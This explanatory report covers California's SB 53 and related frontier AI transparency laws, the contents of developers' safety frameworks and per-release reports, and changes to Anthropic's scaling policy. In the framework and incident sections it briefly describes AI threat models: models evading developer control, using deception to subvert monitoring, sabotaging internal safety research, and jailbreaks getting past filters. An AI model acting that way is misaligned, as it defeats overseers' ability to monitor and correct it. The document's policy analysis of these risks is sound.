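# Transparency Mandates for Large Frontier AI Developers: Safety Frameworks and Per-Release Reports

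## What are these transparency mandates, and where did they come from?

A transparency mandate for frontier AI is a law that requires the companies building the most capable AI models to publish and follow a plan for keeping those models from causing a disaster. It also requires them to publish a report whenever they release a model. In September 2025, California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes comparable duties through its AI Act.

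The model is unusual because developers write the rules they must follow. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the state does not specify the standards or methods that go into the framework, but the law requires the company to follow the ones it sets out. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and then skips the test. It has broken the law, even though SB 53 doesn't itself require that test. A competitor that never made the promise would not break the law by skipping it. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

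Under a licensing system, a company needs a regulator's permission before it sells a product, as drug makers do for medicines. SB 53 requires an AI developer only to publish its report before or at the moment of release, and no official has to read it first. Under prescribed technical standards, the state itself would set the tests, pass marks and safeguards, much as a building code sets the width of a staircase. The usual argument against such standards for AI is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason. The drawback is that two companies with frameworks of very different strictness can both comply, and a company that promises little has few commitments it could breach.

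### Who and what the law covers

Coverage depends on one threshold for the model and another for the company. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that learns from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model under the threshold.

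A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model on that scale, or who has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, whether or not the revenue came from AI. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

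A start-up that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a first training run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, because the total is 1.2 × 10^26. If the start-up and its affiliates took in $300 million last year, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must still publish a short transparency report with each release, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, a short list of serious events, within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers to the authorities. It does not need a framework, and it does not have to publish summaries of risk assessments. The section on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for the start-up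 if it neglects its reporting duties. If the start-up's revenue rises to $600 million this year, or if a company with that much revenue buys it, the full set of duties will then follow.

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below the threshold, even though US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards) than similar American models. More efficient training could also produce dangerous abilities with fewer than 10^26 operations. Only the California Legislature can change the definitions, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether it should.

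The law is also narrow about which harms count. The California Legislature defines a catastrophic risk as one that is both foreseeable and material: the risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses and damage of more than $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

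- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the enacted text, the harm must reach the casualty or damage figure and must come from one of these kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists the figures and the kinds of conduct together, as though any one item were enough.

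The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

On a plain reading, SB 53 covers disasters and leaves out many other serious harms, along with most of what people complain about in AI products. For example, bad medical advice that injures hundreds of people one at a time involves no single incident and no listed conduct. A cyberattack in which human hackers direct a model at every step has meaningful human oversight, so it would not fit the second item, however large the financial losses.

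### From voluntary promises to a statute

Companies were writing safety frameworks before any legislature required them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both called for stronger safeguards as models' dangerous capabilities increased.

The practice then became an international pledge. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* states that signatories that had not yet published a safety framework were to do so before the next summit, in France. Tech Monitor reported that they also agreed to end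 work on any product whose risks they could not mitigate. The pledge had no legal force. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report prepared for the summit, welcomed it but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

California was already attempting one. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, would have required much more than disclosure. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the earlier bill's provisions. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. It would also have had to assess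 the model before release, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. Penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for repeat offences.

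Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. He did not reject regulation altogether, and wrote that California could not afford to wait for a catastrophe.

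He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to find that basis. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. On 17 June 2025 the group released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which bases its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". One of the report's precedents is the tobacco industry, which knew from its own research that smoking caused cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to have that knowledge.

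*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, explains the reasoning. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because regulating too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The account is sympathetic and partly an insiders' one, since Cuéllar co-led the Working Group and Singer was a lead writer of its report.

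Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the early version as largely a whistleblower bill for workers at AI companies. It also provided for a public computing cluster. The bill drew so little attention that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* recorded no timely opposition. On 9 July, three weeks after the Working Group reported, Wiener added the transparency requirements. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented them as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law, and he said on social media that the bill carried "No liability" for the harms that models cause.

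More changes came on 5 September, and nearly all of them narrowed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies would now send assessments of the risks of using their own models in-house to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. Dropping the audits matters most to the law's rationale because, as the committee's analyst observed, they had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Without them, the law supports the "verify" half of the slogan less well than the "trust" half.

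LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. In the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders of the Working Group said that the law "moves us towards" their principles, a more modest claim than saying it fulfils them.

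### Who supported it, and who objected

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, child-safety groups and AI safety organisations backed it, as did Anthropic, the only major developer on the list of supporters. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached consensus. It also argued that, without a legal requirement, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. That is a real argument for a mandate over a pledge, but the position was easy for Anthropic to take because, by its own account, the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did.

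OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the committee that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also worried that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the confidential risk summaries.

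Their best argument against the revenue threshold was that a small company can also build a dangerous model. They could cite the Working Group, which had found that generic thresholds based on the developer "seem to be generally undesirable". The final text only partly addresses this objection. Small frontier developers do have duties, as the start-up example shows, but the legislature spared them the heavier ones and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

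Other critics thought the law was too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

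### The laws enacted by December 2026

- 2 August 2025: the European Union's AI Act begins to apply to general-purpose models, with extra safety duties for the most powerful.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.
- 9 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI systems in California. Neither obliges a developer to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).
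- 1 January 2027: the date on which New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both already enacted, take effect, as reported in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

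## What must a safety framework contain?

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer must cover in it. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law does not prescribe what it should do about any of them.

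A developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it uses outside testers, but it can set the thresholds wherever it likes, and the statute doesn't require it to act on what the testers find. The statute sets no minimum level of safety. It does require the developer to "comply with" its own framework, which makes whatever the developer writes there binding.

### The ten subjects

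Many of the examples below come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores and quotes the published frameworks of twelve companies. The companies wrote these frameworks as voluntary policies, so the examples illustrate good and bad drafting but are not evidence of who complies with SB 53.

1. Standards. The developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A bare answer promises to consider relevant standards. A useful one names the standard, identifies the systems it applies to and explains any departure from it. Amazon, for instance, names the encryption standards it uses (AES-256 GCM and FIPS 140-2 Level 3), which an auditor could check.

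2. Capability thresholds. These are the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer must describe how it defines them and how it finds out whether a model has reached them. It may use several tiers. A promise to act on "meaningful uplift" to weapon-makers is a bare answer unless the developer explains what counts as meaningful. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. A useful answer gives a measurable result and the test that would produce it. OpenAI came close in one area: its threshold for AI self-improvement is a generational advance in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

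3. Safeguards. The developer must describe how it applies mitigations in response to those assessments. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere listed measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs, but did not specify which measures apply at which level of capability. A useful framework pairs each threshold with a safeguard and states how well the safeguard has to work. No company in the sample set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

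4. The decision to release. The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments, and the adequacy of its safeguards, when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Companies do fairly well here. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for their decision protocols, and the better ones identify who decides and on what basis. They are much weaker on what happens if a safeguard is not ready, a contingency that none of the ten subjects expressly covers. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". A useful framework commits the company to wait, and names anyone who can overrule that.

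5. Outside assessors. The developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. "We may consult external experts where appropriate" would be a bare answer. A reader needs to know who does the testing, whether it happens before release, how much access the testers get and whether they can publish their findings freely. All twelve companies scored zero on that last point.

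6. Updates. The developer must describe how it revisits the framework, including any events that trigger a revision, and how it decides that a modified model differs enough from the old one to need a new transparency report. "As needed" settles nothing, whereas a number helps. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in 2024 the company set a full reassessment for every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or every six months of accumulated improvements. A developer could use a trigger of that kind to decide when a new report is due.

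7. Security of unreleased model weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The developer must describe its defences against insiders as well as outsiders. xAI's assurance that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" leaves an outsider nothing to check. A useful answer identifies the attackers that the defences should stop and those they won't. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stricter security standard had to withstand. The change was a retreat, but a reader could see exactly what the company had given up.

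8. Critical safety incidents. The Act recognises four kinds, including the theft of weights that leads to injury or death, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring outside a test. A bare answer mentions an incident response plan. A useful one explains what monitoring would reveal the incident, who can withdraw the model and who reports to the state. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans.

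9. Internal governance. The developer must describe the practices that ensure it does what it has written. In an earlier edition of its framework, Google DeepMind named three councils with a role in these decisions. It replaced them in 2025 with an "appropriate governance function", which is about as bare as an answer can get. A useful framework names a responsible officer, gives staff a protected way to report violations and provides for auditors who are independent of the people they audit. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

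10. Internal use. A model can do damage before any customer touches it, for instance by sabotaging the safety research that its developer has assigned to it. The developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A general promise to monitor staff use would be bare. Useful details include which internal systems the model can alter, what logs the company keeps and what evidence it wants before letting the model work unsupervised. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public ones. The sample as a whole was very weak on loss of control, with a median score of 6% for safeguards, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

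Developers can start from an example framework by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The framework is in the public domain and contains sample wording, with placeholders for each company to fill in. It draws mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice.

### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a developer is worried that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It writes three commitments into its framework:

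- The threshold: in a controlled trial on a harmless stand-in task, people with basic scientific training succeed at least twice as often with the model as with the internet alone.
- The safeguard: if a model reaches that threshold, the company will add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and expert testers must get past it in no more than 1% of their attempts.
- The decision: the chief executive and the head of safety must both approve the release, and neither may do so until the filter has passed.

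In the trial, 18 of the 60 people with only the internet succeed (30%), compared with 42 of the 60 who also have the model (70%). The ratio is 2.3, so the model has reached the threshold. The testers then get past the filter in 24 of 800 attempts (3%), so the filter fails and the company delays the release. Engineers improve the filter, and the testers then succeed in 4 of 800 attempts (0.5%). Both executives approve, and the company releases the model.

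If the company had released the model after the first round, the Attorney General would have had a simple case, because the company had promised 1% and measured 3%. Had it promised only to apply "appropriate safeguards" if it saw "meaningful uplift", releasing the model with the same filter would have been much harder to challenge.

Real results are seldom clear-cut. Anthropic had a threshold, defined in words, that a model would reach if it could "significantly assist" people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, for its most advanced model before it had determined that the model needed them. The protections included classifiers, automated filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

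Nine months later, the company still lacked a clear answer about how risky its models were. Anthropic (2026) explained, when it announced a new version of its policy, that the models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

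A framework needs a rule for inconclusive test results. Without one, a company whose tests are inconclusive can argue that its model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic adopted such a rule in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If there is doubt, the company must apply the safeguard.

Tiers also give a developer time to prepare. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each of its main thresholds. According to *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for assistance with cyberattacks but not the critical level above it. Google responded by testing more often and bringing its safeguards forward.

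### Does the law reward vague promises?

A developer can publish a safety framework that promises only "appropriate safeguards" and have little exposure to a penalty, because such a vague promise is hard to break. Promising a specific figure, such as a 1% failure rate, increases that exposure, so a cautious company lawyer has good reason to take the numbers out.

Frameworks were already vague before the penalty existed. In a study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and her co-authors scored twelve companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 of the United Arab Emirates (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and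 Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score among the twelve on every criterion would have reached 54%.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
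| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades and AI companies could copy them. The low ceiling for risk analysis is easier to excuse, since perhaps nobody yet knows how to do it well. Still, no company stated how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it considered the risk unacceptable, which is a serious omission. None of the ten subjects in SB 53 requires a developer to state how much risk it will accept.

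These marks rate documents, not conduct, against a deliberately aspirational benchmark. The scorers gave credit for having a process, even a poor one. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its written commitments were more explicit, but the AI Safety Index, which covers much more than frameworks, ranks Google DeepMind higher. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the components that the same twelve policies share, starting with capability thresholds.

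The most troubling finding for SB 53 is how easily companies can remove specific wording from their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared two editions of xAI's framework and found that between February and August 2025, the company dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with "may notify". Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated AI research had included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress, which the company changed in September 2025 to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Both companies made these edits before Newsom signed SB 53, so they were not reacting to a penalty already in force, but the Act gives them no reason to put the numbers back.

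Parts of the reply to this objection are strong. A developer cannot simply skip an awkward subject, because failing to publish a "compliant document" carries the same maximum penalty as breaking a promise. The definition also calls for documented protocols, and the Attorney General could argue that a page of "as appropriate" is not a protocol. A company also cannot lawfully present a weak practice as a strong one, because the ban on misleading statements covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Publication also allows side-by-side comparisons like SaferAI's, which can embarrass a company that promises less than its rivals.

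Writing numerical thresholds into the statute would also have had drawbacks. Anthropic's trouble with its biological tests suggests that a passing score enacted in 2025 might have become uninformative within a year or so.

How far the reply succeeds depends on how vague a document can be and still comply. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. As written, SB 53 deals well with developers that disclose nothing or make false statements, but badly with those that hedge carefully.

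### Changing a framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Whenever it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Legislature did not define a material change. Removing an approval step from the release process would surely qualify, and fixing a broken link would not. It is unclear whether replacing one biology test with another would. Developers do not need government approval for a change, and nothing in the text forbids them to lower their own standards. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a company could weaken a safeguard on the 1st of the month, release a model on the 10th and explain the change on the 30th, although a court might well hold it to the version on its website until it posted the new one.

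The rule still improves on what came before. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for their 2025 revisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. If either made a comparable change to a framework under SB 53, it would have to give the public a reason, and a misleading reason could break the law.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

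Anthropic's voluntary policy shows how much a company can change its safety commitments, and how much it can explain when it does. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this idea as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But it also said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the overall risk.

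Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral promise. The new policy has four capability thresholds:

- significant help with chemical or biological weapons of known kinds, for people with basic technical backgrounds;
- significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19;
- enough autonomy and access to sensitive systems for a model to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
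- the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which Anthropic tests for now by asking whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the two-years-in-one test, in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it would then delay only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, while its own protections lag behind theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a rival that has such a model and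 has not contained the risk.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Anthropic added a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it.

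Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem: if a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and it saw little interest in safety rules in Washington. It added that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to build, citing research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that defining its higher levels loosely enough to pass them would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

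The case against the rewrite is that a promise to pause matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and it requires none while rivals are far behind and the thresholds are distant. Anthropic withdrew its promise after its models had, by its own account, clearly approached some of the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, who scored version 2.2, also report a concern among researchers that when a safety standard depends on competitors, a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the rest. That concern applies more strongly to version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues do credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length.

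Anthropic's argument about a lone pause is plausible, and it has since been consistent about the remedy. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that all frontier developers be required to test their models for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results. But outsiders can hardly check the new promises, because they depend on the company's private judgement of its rivals. Anthropic itself warns that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of its conditions has been met.

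To comply with SB 53, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major developer had yet detailed its plans. Anthropic said the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control, as well as how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, with examples such as threats to human existence, while the compliance framework uses California's definition.

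If that division holds, the duty to comply and the 30-day rule apply to the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic could then drop the pause from its voluntary policy without breaching SB 53 or having to publish a justification under it. When Anthropic released the compliance framework, it praised the Act for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, it openly dropped the pause from its voluntary policy, which the Act does not require.

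The legal ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers statements in the voluntary policy, because it applies wherever a developer makes them. Anthropic also continues to revise the policy. The changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between 2 April and 8 July, and Anthropic has posted marked-up copies showing the changes in at least the first three.

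## What must the report published with each model release contain?

Each transparency report covers one frontier model, while a developer's framework covers all of them. Outsiders can learn from the report whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework and how the model performed. Section 22757.12(c) of SB 53 lists eleven items for the report. Every frontier developer must publish seven of them, and large frontier developers must publish all eleven.

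### The eleven items

The seven basic items describe the product and its maker:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any restrictions or conditions that apply generally to its use.

A small developer could fit all of this on one page. A large developer must add summaries of four more things:

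- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

The California Legislature did not specify how long or detailed a summary must be. It also tied the risk assessments to the framework, so any gap in the framework carries over into the report. If a developer's framework calls for tests of biological and cyber risk but not of loss of control, the report has no loss-of-control result to summarise.

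The enacted text does not require the report to give a general account of the model's capabilities or limitations. A law firm's client alert, the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), makes the report sound fuller than it is by describing it as a summary of the model's capabilities, limitations and safety results. The text does not require information about training data either, although a separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about that.

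Under the Act, developers can publish the required information as part of a larger document, such as a system card. The card must still cover all eleven items, so a 200-page card that never mentions outside evaluators would be incomplete. It is less clear whether a card can link to required information instead of including it. A card that gives the conclusion of a risk assessment and links to the full reasoning should be safe, because the Act requires only a summary. A card with only the link would be harder to defend.

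### When is the report due?

A developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with," deploying the model. Publishing at launch is enough, so customers may start using the model before anyone outside the company has read about its risks.

A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition has no minimum number of users and no exception for restricted access. Opening a chatbot to the public, posting a model's weights for download and selling access through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model) all count as deployment.

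A release to a few vetted customers counts too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a single report on two versions of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations. Those customers are still third parties, so on a plain reading Mythos 5.1 needed a report too.

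Use by the developer's own staff does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months without publishing a report, although a large developer must send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. The definition also excludes giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model. For example, METR had 10 business days of API access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, plainly for evaluation (METR, 2026).

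Customer trials are harder to classify. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a developer at the software company Clio who gave the model a large engineering task across six code repositories and left it running unattended overnight. Such a customer is both evaluating the model and using it for work. The Act doesn't limit how many testers there can be or how long they can keep access. A few customers trying a model shortly before launch look like evaluators, but six months of use by thousands of paying customers looks like a release, even if the developer calls it a "preview".

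### When does an update need a new report?

A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but the Legislature did not define the phrase. Each large developer sets its own criteria in its framework. Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duty, but they don't have to publish a framework explaining their criteria.

A developer should surely have to publish a new report after extra training that doubles a model's success at breaking into computer systems, but not after changing the colour of the chat window. The hard cases are those in which the weights stay the same. Suppose a company releases a model with a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology, then removes the filter for everyone six months later. Its lawyers could argue that the Act regulates models and that the filter isn't part of the model. But the danger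 to the public has increased, and the original report describes safeguards that no longer exist. Courts must also construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. The better reading seems to be that the company must publish a new report, but the text does not settle the matter.

Small updates could also add up to a much more dangerous model without triggering a report if the developer compares each version only with the one before it. A sensible framework would have the developer compare the current model with the one in the last report and ask whether the differences could change the result of a risk assessment. Anthropic's 2024 rule, which counted accumulated improvements, is a precedent.

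### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the model on 22 September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it has the same date. The table below compares Anthropic's disclosures with the eleven items. Three entries come from the Fable 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, and show Anthropic's standard wording. Anthropic tends to reuse its introductions, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* about an earlier card. The right-hand column is an invented report from a developer that wants to disclose as little as it can.

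| Item | Anthropic, September 2026 | An invented minimal report |
|---|---|---|
| Website | anthropic.com | A web address |
| Contact | Link to a support page (Fable 5.1 card) | An email address |
| Release date | 22 September 2026 | A date |
| Languages | "Multilingual", with varying quality and no list in the introduction (Fable 5.1 card) | "English and others" |
| Output | Text only (Fable 5.1 card) | "Text" |
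| Intended uses | Coding, computer use, scientific reasoning, long professional tasks | "General assistance" |
| Restrictions | Usage policy; most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model; biology researchers can apply for wider access | "See our terms of service" |
| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment, cyberattacks | "We assessed catastrophic risks" |
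| Results | Could help with known weapons but not novel ones; no sustained doubling of research speed; misalignment risk "low" | "Risks were acceptable" |
| Outside evaluators | METR and Frontier Design, with details of METR's work | "External experts took part" |
| Other steps | Expanded biological safeguards; a wider margin against jailbreaks | "We applied appropriate safeguards" |

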